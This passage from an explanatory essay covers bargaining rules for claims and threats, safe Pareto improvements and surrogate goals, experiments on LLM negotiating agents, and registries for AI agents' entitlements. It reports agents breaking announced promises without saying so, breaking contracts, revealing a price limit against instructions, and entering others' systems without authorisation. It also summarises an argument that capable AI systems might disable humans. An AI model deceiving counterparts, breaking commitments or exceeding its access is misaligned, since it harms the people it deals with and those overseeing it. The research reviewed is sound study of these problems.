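The two tactics can also reinforce each other. Under the constrained Nash solution, the larger claim alone gains Ben nothing, but after the threat it raises the cap and gains him another 10.

This exchange doesn't occur under every rule. The equal awards rule would give Ann and Ben 50 each in every column, but Ann would then get nothing extra for her larger claim.

Whether the exchange is good depends on the evidence for the claims. If a signed contract fixes Ben's claim at 60, he can't raise it, and the claim-egalitarian solution leaves him with no profitable tactic in this example. If nothing backs his claim, he can gain 10 by exaggerating it, without making a threat.

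### An offer from someone else

The claim-egalitarian solution ignores Ben's threat because it ignores the disagreement point, even when that point reflects a legitimate alternative. Suppose Ben makes no threat but has a lawful offer of 50 from someone else. He will turn down a share of 40 and take the offer, which leaves Ann with nothing. She would have done better to give him slightly more than 50.

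The other solutions in the table do take the offer into account. The Nash solution raises Ben's share to 75, the constrained version gives him 60, and the proportional solution gives him 55.6. Bossert's extended claim-egalitarian solution, in which nobody falls below their disagreement payoff, gives him 50. The offer sets his minimum, but he gets no share of what the two gain beyond it.

Ray and Vohra (2024) treat the alternatives of subgroups similarly when several parties bargain together. What a subgroup could get by itself rules out some agreements, but the parties subtract only their individual disagreement payoffs before sharing the gains.

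Using alternatives only as minimums still leaves some harm profitable. If Ann scared off the person who made Ben the offer, his share under the extended solution would fall back to 40 and hers would rise from 50 to 60. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep counting the offer after Ann had destroyed it. They would then have to agree on what Ben would have had without her interference, which would reopen the dispute about the baseline.

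### Ignoring the power to destroy

The *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is meant to give weight to each party's real alternatives without rewarding anyone for being able to cause harm. It is based on what each party would do in its own interest, rather than what it could do to hurt the other.

Suppose the owner of a workshop can run his machines noisily, which is worth 30 to him and nothing to his neighbour, or quietly, which is worth 20 to him and 40 to her. Running them quietly gives the larger total, 60. The CoCo value gives the owner 45 and the neighbour 15, because he would be 30 ahead of her if he ran the machines noisily. If he installs a siren that would harm her by 40 and him not at all when sounded, the CoCo value gives him 65 and her −5.

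The ROSE value gives the owner 30, the most he could get by doing what is best for himself, and leaves the neighbour the other 30. She therefore pays him 10 to run the machines quietly. The siren doesn't change this split, because sounding it doesn't make him any better off.

When both parties have choices to make, the ROSE value averages two cases. In each case, one party commits to an action, knowing that the other will respond in its own interest. The party that has committed can then pay the other just enough to choose the response that is best for both together. The most it can keep is

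S = the largest total − the other's best payoff for itself

where it commits to whichever action makes this difference largest. The other party gets the rest of M. Averaging over who commits first gives the first party

½M + ½(S₁ − S₂)

This has the same form as the CoCo value, with extractable surplus in place of the lead in a fight. A device that destroys h of the other party's payoff, whatever that party does, lowers both the largest total and that party's best payoff by h. The difference between the two stays the same, so the device's owner gains nothing from it.

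To achieve this, the ROSE value violates a principle behind the CoCo value, that having more actions to choose from can never hurt you. Suppose two drivers are heading straight at each other and the first driver's steering has failed, so the second should swerve. Under the principle, repairing the steering can't leave the first driver worse off, so the second must still give way even though the first could now easily swerve. It seems more reasonable to give way only to a driver who has no choice.

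The ROSE value gives odd results for ordinary sales. A baker with a loaf he would otherwise throw away gets almost nothing for it, however much the customer wants it, because keeping the loaf does him no good. If he agrees on a price before baking, he gets little more than the cost of the ingredients. Most people would say he may ask for more because the loaf is his. The workshop owner, by contrast, receives 10 for stopping the noise whether or not he had any right to make it. The ROSE value uses self-interest as its baseline, so it goes wrong when what people have a right to do differs from what is in their interest to do.

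The answer also depends on how we describe the sale. If we treat it as an agreement on a price, which needs both parties' consent, the same approach puts the price halfway between what the loaf is worth to the baker and what it is worth to the customer. Ann and Ben also need each other's consent, so they get 50 each, halfway between Ann getting everything and Ben getting everything. Ben's threat doesn't change this if they are dividing only the 100, because 100 is still the most he can ask for. If he can also demand money that Ann already has, the threat pays as much as it does under the Nash solution.

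The ROSE value's inventor doubts that it resists *conditional* threats, which harm the other party only if she doesn't do what the threatener wants. Suppose the neighbour can park in front of the workshop, which is worth 10 to her and nothing to the owner, or behind it, which is worth 6 to her and 8 to him. Parking behind gives the larger total, 14. If the owner commits first, he has to leave her with 10 to make her park behind, so he keeps 4. The split is the same if she commits first, so his ROSE value is 4.

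Now he wires the siren so that it sounds only when she parks in front. If he commits first, her best option is to park behind, which gives her 6 and him 8. If she commits first, he still gets 4. His average rises to 6, so the threat gains him 2. A siren ten times as loud would gain him no more, because it only has to make the front space unattractive. The author considers this a big improvement on the CoCo value but not a complete solution. If both parties became very good at making such threats, the result would be close to a coin toss over who gets their way entirely.

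### Refusing some of the time

All of these rules require both parties to accept the same one. Ann can also protect herself without Ben's agreement, by choosing how she responds to unfair demands. She could always refuse them, but she would lose a lot if Ben went ahead anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, suggested that she instead accept unfair demands just rarely enough that Ben doesn't gain by making them.

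Suppose someone proposes to keep 6 out of 10 and you think 5 would be fair. If you accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, you still get 4 most of the time, but the proposer gets slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to propose an equal split.

Ann can apply this to Ben's threat. Say she considers the claim-egalitarian division fair, with 60 for her and 40 for him, and Ben demands 70. If she accepts with probability p, and he gets nothing when she refuses, she needs

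p × 70 < 40

so she gives in slightly less than 57 percent of the time. Ben then averages just under 40 and gains nothing by threatening her. But if he does it anyway, Ann's average payoff is only about zero, because she gets 30 when she gives in and −40 when she refuses. Always giving in would bring her 30, and always refusing would bring her −40. The policy helps her only if Ben knows about it in advance and takes it into account.

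Ann can give in more often if carrying out the threat would lower Ben's own payoff. If it would lower his payoff by 20, she can give in up to two thirds of the time. She therefore needs to know his payoffs fairly well. If she knew nothing about them, she would have to refuse every time to be sure of not rewarding the threat.

Under this policy, honest disagreements lead to failure less often than if Ann refused every offer she considered unfair. If Ben makes no threat and sincerely believes that 50 each is fair, Ann accepts slightly less than 80 percent of the time. Otherwise both get nothing, so each averages about 40.

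Under the policy, Ann uses claims to judge which demands are excessive, not to set the division directly. But the policy doesn't protect her against inflated claims. If Ben persuades her that he is owed 80, she will consider 50 his fair share and accept a demand for 50 every time.

It also has trouble with repeated offers. Suppose you always accept an equal split of the 10 after refusing something worse. A proposer can then begin by asking for 9, which you accept a little over half of the time, and ask for 5 if you refuse. The proposer gets about 7 on average. To prevent this, you have to end the talks when you refuse, but then you also miss later offers that the other side would have improved for good reasons.

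A more basic difficulty is that Ben can use Ann's method against her. She commits to a response that doesn't reward threats, hoping he will notice and stop making them, but he can commit to making threats whatever her policy is, hoping she will notice and give in. Nothing in the structure of the situation determines whose commitment should come first. If both hold firm, Ann suffers the harm and both lose the agreement.

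### Making conflict less costly

Another approach is to limit the damage when talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, has a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

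One example is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Ann sends an AI agent to negotiate for her and designs it to treat the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than her losing 40. Ben's best threat is now to delete the file. The agent gives in as often as it would have to the original threat, but when it refuses, Ann loses only the file. With the probabilities from the previous example, her average payoff rises from about zero to 17, and Ben's stays just under 40. If Ben would have lost more by hurting Ann than by deleting the file, he gains as well.

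In another version, the agents bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

Neither method makes threats less profitable. Ben still gets 70 whenever Ann's agent gives in. The Center sees an advantage in preserving each side's bargaining power, as such changes do, because neither side has to fear that taking part will weaken its position. The parties also don't have to agree on what would be fair, whereas dividing by claims requires them to agree on the claims or at least on how to count them.

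The main worry is that people may take more risks if they know that failure will do them little harm. If Ann has only a file to lose, she may instruct her agent to refuse more often. Ben would then get less than before, so he might insist on threatening Ann herself. He has reason to accept the surrogate goal only if it doesn't make her agent bargain harder.

Researchers haven't settled exactly what this condition should require. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part meets participation independence. But it fails foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known beforehand that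 the other side would refuse.

Each party might prefer a different change that would benefit everyone, which creates a new bargaining problem. According to the Center, a 2024 paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which all the parties would choose the same improvement, leaving nobody worse off than if they had fully given in to the others' demands. In our example, Ann would be sure of at least 30 even if the talks failed.

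These conditions are demanding. The agents commit at the same time, don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them, and can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the commitments may not have to be simultaneous, but it hasn't yet checked this carefully.

Early decisions could also rule out these methods. Two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60 percent of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. Forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval is generally sensible, but it might prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't reach anyone to approve the change.

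The order of the steps may matter too. If Ann's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it still has the file to lose when it sets its demands. If Ann sets the demands herself after planning to use a surrogate, she can ask for too much at little risk. Ben would have good reason to trust the arrangement in the first case and to refuse it in the second.

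## How do current AI agents bargain over prior claims?

Surrogate goals and division rules help only if the bargaining agents respond to them as planned. Most current AI agents run on *language models*, systems that learn from huge amounts of text and are then trained to follow instructions. Developers don't program these agents with a fixed rule for handling old promises, so researchers need experiments to find out how the agents treat them.

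No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language models unequal claims, whether earned, promised or recorded, and then had them divide a sum too small to meet those claims, as Gächter and Riedl did with students. The closest studies each cover only part of the question. An agent might mention a claim without giving up anything for it, or let a claim change the division but ignore it once doing so would earn the agent more.

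### A price on record

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller still does better to accept. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

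A contract can help by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000. If no other sale is possible, the buyer will use the option only for an adapted product, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting it. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, the $15,000 is just a price on record and shouldn't affect anyone who cares only about money.

It did affect people. In a 2011 experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, sellers adapted the product more often with this renegotiable option than with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract acted as a reference point, as in Hart and Moore's theory. Yao and colleagues ran the same game with two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in 96 business scenarios. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the seller adapted the product:

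| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 0 |
| None, but the instructions mention $15,000 as a common price | Not tested | 0 |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Option at $15,000, no other sale possible | 90.9 | 100 |
| Option at $15,000, buyer may offer less | 67.2 | 0 |

No AI seller adapted the product under the renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues couldn't observe in these games whether a buyer would pay the recorded price to a seller who had made a real sacrifice. To test this, they told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted the product. None of these buyers used the option or offered more than $1,000.

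The prompts told each agent to maximise its own side's profit. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction in a second experiment, sellers still never adapted the product under the renegotiable option, so the instruction may not fully explain the agents' behaviour. They also checked whether the agents were following a simple rule such as "adapt if there is an option" by setting the option price so low that the buyer would buy the product anyway. Adapting it would then only have cost the seller money, and no seller did it.

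This still differs considerably from the Vienna experiment, because nobody had earned the $15,000 and the contract openly allowed the buyer to offer less, so no agent broke a promise. But the human subjects played under similar terms, and the recorded price seems to have mattered to them.

### Claims as seen by an outsider

Language models give weight to claims when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 24 model configurations and 108 people in China read 42 short stories about disputed objects and divided 100 points among the claimants to show how strongly the object belonged to each.

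On average, a model's answers matched a person's about as closely as two people's answers matched each other. But the models agreed with one another more than people did, and they divided the points more evenly. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (everyone gets the same), the models averaged 0.79 and the people 0.51.

In one story, someone forges a sword from another person's iron. One group of people gave the smith about 14 of the 100 points and a larger group gave about 70, while the models clustered around 70. In another story, someone uncovers a piece of amber but loses it to a wave before picking it up, and a second person later finds it. People mostly gave the second finder all 100 points, while one group of models gave the second finder about 40 and another gave about 70.

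The models also gave a later holder about 16 points more in stories where other people recognised that holder as the owner. Humans gave the later holder slightly less in those stories. The stories differed in other ways too, so recognition may not be the cause, but this kind of recognition could decide a dispute over past use.

Xiao and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether these judgments guide what a model does. People with no stake in a dispute also apply claims more consistently than the people bargaining over it, so a model that awards the smith 70 points as a judge might still demand the whole sword when it represents the owner of the iron.

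Games that test fairness could show whether an AI agent would respect a prior claim, but they usually leave out any history. In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model only a partner and $100 to divide. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used this game and the *ultimatum game*, in which the other player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. People typically give away 20 to 30 percent in the dictator game and offer 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. Either game would test prior claims if the prompt added that the other player had earned $80 of the $100. Each model would need its own comparison because, as the second paper's title indicates, models from different companies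 and generations differ in how cooperative they are.

### Opening demands

Opening demands are claims too, even if they aren't entitlements, and they strongly influenced older models. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), which used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the opposing seller in some tests, found that the first offer pulled the final price towards it and explained most of the variation in final prices.

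*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with small GPT models in a price negotiation. People opened near the middle of the range that both sides could accept and settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, even when they were the seller. Some AI sellers also revealed their minimum price despite instructions not to.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with agents for both customers and businesses, the first business to make a proposal had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. Accepting the first proposal rewards speed more than large demands, but an agent that doesn't compare offers is also easy to overcharge.

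These habits would reward inflated claims. They also make prior claims harder to study, because a promised salary of 1,660 points might influence an agent only because it is the first large number the agent reads. A good experiment would need a control group that sees the same number without the promise. The reference price in the experiment by Yao and colleagues was such a control, and offers stayed close to zero, so the newest models may be less swayed by such numbers.

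Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they would sell or buy and at what prices. Their agents then bargained without further human input and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher on average, and this accounted for almost all of the $6 difference. The higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or those sellers may have had better things to sell.

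The strength of the model had a clearer effect. In two further runs, Anthropic randomly assigned some people its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to represent them instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus sold an item in one run and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, so they may not notice when a weak agent gives away something they were owed.

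Instructions seem to have mattered more in the large competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), where people submitted prompts for negotiating agents. Agents with warmer prompts did better overall, and those with more dominant prompts got more for themselves when they reached a deal. The results may differ because competitors wrote their prompts to win, whereas Anthropic's employees only mentioned a preferred style in an interview. Neither study gave one side a stronger prior claim to what the agents were dividing.

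Developers can also train agents to bargain harder. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a negotiation that took place after such training as an example of skilled anchoring. The buyer, whose budget is $56, offers $30 and says it can go no higher, and the seller accepts. Training an agent to win like this gives it an incentive to overstate claims that nobody can check.

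### When breaking a promise pays

Several studies have tested whether agents keep commitments they could profit from breaking. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games. Each player publicly announced an action and then privately chose what to do. The models acted against their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

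That figure probably exaggerates how unreliable the models are. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Some of the broken promises also didn't harm the group, such as when two people have offered to do a one-person job and one of them drops out.

Agents also break contracts they negotiated themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer and a caterer agree on a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices change and some food spoils. Nothing enforces the contract. Depending on the model and the setting, agents broke it against a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 percent of trials, and making the contract easier to fulfil didn't help much. Telling the agents not to break it, or adding institutional incentives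 to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents then earned considerably less.

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes kept deals to their own disadvantage. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Five coding agents, each with its own task and deadline, shared a computer. They bid credits for time on it, negotiated, and voted on the order in which they would use it. Their instructions were to decide mainly by the bids, but agents running on recent models made their own rules, cited them in later rounds, and reminded one another of earlier deals.

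But an agent can cite a promise without giving anything up to keep it. Another agent voted as it had promised while noting that the combined votes would probably still put it in third place. Kumar and colleagues therefore had other language models look for rounds in which an agent gave up a better option to stay loyal to a partner. They found this in 11 percent of rounds with Claude Opus 5, 9 percent with GLM-5.2, 6 percent with GLM-5.3 and 1 percent with Kimi K3. They found no such rounds with four older or smaller models. These are percentages of all rounds, not just those in which an agent could have gained by breaking a deal, so they don't show how reliably the agents kept their deals.

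Memory appears to be necessary for such deals. When GLM-5.3 could remember earlier rounds, it formed alliances in 27 percent of rounds and traded favours in 18 percent. Without memory, it did neither. This may be why the agents in the game with the $15,000 option ignored the recorded price, since they met only once and had no reputation to protect. Even with memory, many deals eventually gave way to bidding wars. Some alliances also honoured a partner's claim over an equally good claim from another agent.

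In 2026, AI agents also entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Agents therefore don't always honour a recorded right, even outside experiments.

### Imitation, prompts and new models

A model may treat claims as people do only because it has read about what people do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) described human experiments to language models before asking them to choose between gambles. The Qwen model weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, but only about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about gain-seeking people. The size of the experiment described made little difference.

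Imitation may also explain some results on fairness. Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often after prompts that evoked sadness or disgust, as people do. But the models may have learned this pattern from the many published studies of the game. Similarly, a model trained on reports of the Vienna experiments might give the quiz winner 60 percent without having any general tendency to respect claims.

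The wording of a prompt can change the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. The models bid 2.67 too little on average, and 3.44 too little when the payment was described as a loss. The paper says simple loss aversion predicts the opposite, but this is debatable, because a bidder who dislikes paying might well bid less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, warns that its results show how agents divide gains under one set of prompts, not a built-in bias of the models.

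Models also change quickly. Kimi K2.6 formed no alliances and traded no favours in the shared-computer experiment, while Kimi K3, a much larger model released about three months later, did both. Most of the evidence on opening demands comes from models that were already old by 2026. Anyone who relies on an agent to respect claims would have to retest each new version with the prompts and memory it will have in use.

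## How could AI agents' entitlements be settled before a dispute?

An AI agent that respects a claim today may ignore it after its next update, so it seems safer to settle claims through shared systems outside the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems *agent infrastructure*. It compares training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which also restrain people who drive badly.

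This infrastructure would include a registry of who may use what. For other parties to recognise an entry as an entitlement, they need to know who holds it and what it covers. They also need a record they can check, a rule for shortages, and someone to enforce the result.

### Objects, records and enforcement

A right to "computing time" could mean 500 processors at any moment, half of whatever a cluster can run, or a number of hours a month when the operator has spare capacity. On a cluster of 1,000 processors, the first two are equal until some of the processors fail. A right to use data needs a stated purpose and an end date. A budget needs a limit on total spending, and an agent with a right to do a task needs to know whether anyone else may do it too.

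*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a public registry that could hold such details. Each registered entity signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key in the registry. Web browsers already check websites' identities in much the same way. The registry entry can also limit an agent's power to commit its owner, for example by capping the amount at $10,000 or setting an end date. A transaction outside these limits fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

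A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents carry signed credentials from third parties, such as a marketplace confirming a seller's past sales. Buyers then have to trust the marketplace instead of the seller, which helps only if the marketplace gains nothing by lying.

The operator's software can enforce the division of computing time by refusing to give any party more than its share. Data are harder to control, because someone who returns them can still keep a copy. Chan and colleagues also propose *rollbacks*, which void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback can return a payment but can't undo a missed deadline.

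### Who can hold an entitlement?

Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, adds that the law imposes duties only on persons, so AI agents currently have none. For now, a person or organisation behind the agent has to hold any entitlement. Chan and colleagues describe *identity binding*, in which someone verifies the identity of that person or organisation and ties it to the agent, without necessarily making it public.

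Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would go further and let highly capable AI systems hold rights themselves. They expect such systems to have goals that people don't share. People and AI systems would then each do best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did, although the conflict would be very damaging.

According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little to change this. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, explains that peace without trade is fragile, because a slight shift in power could make an attack worthwhile again. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, they and humans would both profit from trade and would lose those profits if they fought. Salib and Goldstein's commentary for LawAI points out that corporations and states already have these rights. But the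 argument depends on each side continuing to need the other, and an AI system that could produce everything it wanted would lose little if trade stopped.

An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues, however, that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person acting for it.

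Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a compromise called the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, including computing power, and others can sue it. The human owner gives an AI manager the company's secret key, and the manager can pass limited authority to other agents.

Argentina may pass the first law of this kind. Its government sent Congress a bill on "Automated Companies" on 29 May, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). The company, not the AI program, would hold the rights, duties and assets, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* explains. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage its AI systems cause. But iProfesional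 cites researchers who found that the bill's original text allowed boards made up of AI agents. In August, the governing party's leader in the Senate said the party would seek an amendment to make humans responsible for these companies. The Senate was still debating the bill when iProfesional published its report.

The Argentine ministry behind the bill argues, in La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, that an AI agent can't take real risks without assets of its own and limited liability. But limited liability makes false claims harder to deter. Suppose a company gains 50 from a false claim if it isn't caught, and only pays a penalty if it is. If the company has only 20 to lose, an inspector must catch more than 71 percent of false claims to make lying unprofitable. If the company has to deposit 200 before registering any claim, catching slightly more than 20 percent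 is enough.

### Who gets what at the start?

The simplest method is delegation, in which an agent can use only what its owner already has and chooses to hand over. This fits existing law and creates no new claims. But it carries every existing inequality into the agents' dealings, and it can't divide anything nobody owns yet.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for computing power, data and priority in the queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *envy test* requires that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one user's agent spends them all on computing power while the other's spends them all on data. If both faced the same prices, each could have bought what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy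 the other.

An auction without equal budgets would give most of the resources to whoever had the most money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, need some other protection.

A prior-use rule would entitle each party to the amount it has been using, as recorded in a computing cluster's logs. As with water rights on a river, this protects existing users but encourages a race to build up claims, in this case by running pointless programs. Newcomers would have no entitlement at first.

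Delegation seems best for a firm's own money and data, and an auction in which agents have equal budgets seems best for a public computing centre. Prior use seems best as temporary protection while a system is being changed.

### A cluster loses half its capacity

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, share a cluster of 1,000 processors. They have paid for recorded claims to 500, 300 and 200 processors respectively, and each has an agent that submits its jobs. A power fault then shuts down half the cluster.

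The operator's software first checks each agent's signature, the dates on its claim, and whether another agent is already using the same claim. The firms also need a way to check the operator. It could report that only 450 processors still work and secretly rent out the other 50, so an independent meter should confirm the number.

The software then divides the remaining 500 processors by the rule in the firms' contracts:

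| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 166.7 | 166.7 | 166.7 |
| Equal losses | 333.3 | 133.3 | 33.3 |
| Talmud | 250 | 150 | 100 |

The proportional and Talmud rules agree because both are self-dual and exactly half is missing, so each firm keeps half of its claim.

If a second fault leaves only 300 processors, the proportional rule gives the firms 150, 90 and 60, whether the operator starts from the original claims or from the shares after the first fault. The Talmud rule gives them 100 each from the original claims but 175, 75 and 50 from the reduced shares, so it is less suitable for equipment that can fail in stages.

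No rule based only on claims takes urgency into account. If Cedar has a deadline that night and needs 150 processors, it can pay Alder for the use of 50. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar trade, where two agents want the same holiday accommodation and one compensates the other for giving way. The operator could also auction all 500 processors and divide the proceeds among the firms according to their claims. The most urgent jobs would then run, and a firm that got fewer processors than its share would receive money instead.

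#### Where a false claim could enter

A claim is easiest to inflate before the fault. Cedar could reserve 400 processors when it needs only 200, much as a retailer over-orders in a shortage. Having to pay for 200 spare processors every day would discourage this, unless Cedar could rent them out at little cost.

The recorded claims are hard to change after the fault, but an agent may exaggerate anything that isn't on record. If the contract gave priority to medical work, for example, agents would have reason to label more of their jobs as medical. A thief with Birch's secret key could also use Birch's claim. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the law would treat anything signed with the key as the company's own act, so Birch would bear the loss.

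#### Where a threat could enter

Suppose Alder also supplies Birch with data, and Alder's agent says it will cut off access unless Birch hands over 50 processors. If the registry lists Birch's right to the data until December, Alder is threatening to take away something both firms have recognised as Birch's. If the right ends that night, Alder is offering to renew it in exchange for 50 processors. Both firms accepted the registry's record as the baseline before either had a reason to dispute it.

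The registry helps only with things on record. Alder's agent could instead threaten to reveal an embarrassing fact about Birch, and the registry would not help decide whether the agent may do so.

Agents could also use the appeal process as a threat. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of review. AI overseers watch for problems, automated judges can freeze accounts or transactions while they gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Suppose Cedar's agent could complain that Birch's claim expired last week, and an automated judge would then freeze Birch's 150 processors for six hours. Birch would lose 900 processor-hours even if its claim turned out to be valid, so Cedar could demand 20 processors in exchange for not complaining.

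It would be safer to let Birch keep working during the appeal and give back the processor time later if it loses. Cedar could put down a deposit, which it would lose if its complaint proved baseless. Human experts would be needed only in cases like one where Birch sent its renewal on time but the operator's system failed to log it.

### Copies, successors and outsiders

Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection. If every agent had its own entitlement, an agent could easily get more by copying itself. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, notes that nobody can guarantee an agent is the only copy unless it is tied to particular hardware. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions. An entitlement should therefore belong to the person or company behind the agents, so that running more copies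 doesn't increase their share.

The registry must also limit what the copies can do together. If each of the seventeen copies may spend up to $100, together they can spend $1,700. Two copies of Birch's agent might also each start a job that needs all 150 of its processors, so the operator has to subtract both jobs from the same account.

Owners can multiply too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a unique human stands behind each account, for example through an iris scan, but this doesn't stop a firm from setting up subsidiaries. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding new companies to discourage this, but a fee of 10 won't deter anyone if each new company receives 100 credits. Equal endowments are therefore safest when they go to people. Dividing in proportion to recorded claims avoids the problem, because splitting a claim doesn't change the total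 awarded for it.

Copies may also disagree with one another. An agent that wants to complete a task itself may regard a copy as a rival. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's manager to give broad authority only to agents that share its goals, since others could waste the company's resources. A-corps whose managers choose badly would run out of money and computing power. Markets are supposed to discipline ordinary firms in this way, but nobody has tested whether this works for A-corps, and a badly run one could do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt.

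Putting the entitlement in a company's name also helps when a new model replaces an old one, because the company continues to exist. Its claims and promises need to stay together, or Alder could move its claim to 500 processors to a new company and leave the old one with its debts. Many legal systems already let creditors undo such transfers. Reputation should carry over less easily, because an old model's record of honest dealing is weak evidence about its successor.

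Agents outside the scheme are harder to deal with. Firms may refuse to trade with an agent that has no registered company behind it, and Arbel and colleagues think many sellers of computing power would. But they don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because the victim of a drone accident doesn't choose to interact with the drone, and an agent can present false credentials. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public. Tomašev and colleagues mention that a law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents.

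Compulsory registration would also give whoever runs the registry the power to exclude people. A research group that had no money when the three firms reserved the whole cluster might have a reasonable claim to some of it. The operator could keep a few processors unassigned for such cases, but the firms would then have fewer to use in normal times.

### When first shares last too long

Circumstances also change when nothing has failed. If new processors are twice as fast, a reservation for 500 of them is worth twice as much as when Alder made it. Claims set as percentages adjust to changes in capacity, but not to changes in what people need. End dates and regular reviews can help, though they make it riskier to build a service that depends on the entitlement.

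Tomašev and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which wealthy users buy better agents, which win better deals and make those users wealthier still. A fixed rule for dividing resources in a shortage removes part of this advantage, because a skilled negotiator gets no more from the division than an unskilled one. The rule doesn't correct the original shares, so if those came from past wealth or past use, the registry would protect the existing inequality.

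Shares could instead change slowly. Suppose each firm returned a tenth of its claim every year, and the operator divided the returned claims equally among the three. The gap between Alder and Cedar would shrink by a tenth each year, from 300 processors to about 143 after seven years. Alder could plan for these losses, although it would want a lower price if it had paid for a permanent claim. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest issuing new credits at regular intervals, so that bids reflect people's changing priorities.

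### Should the rules come early?

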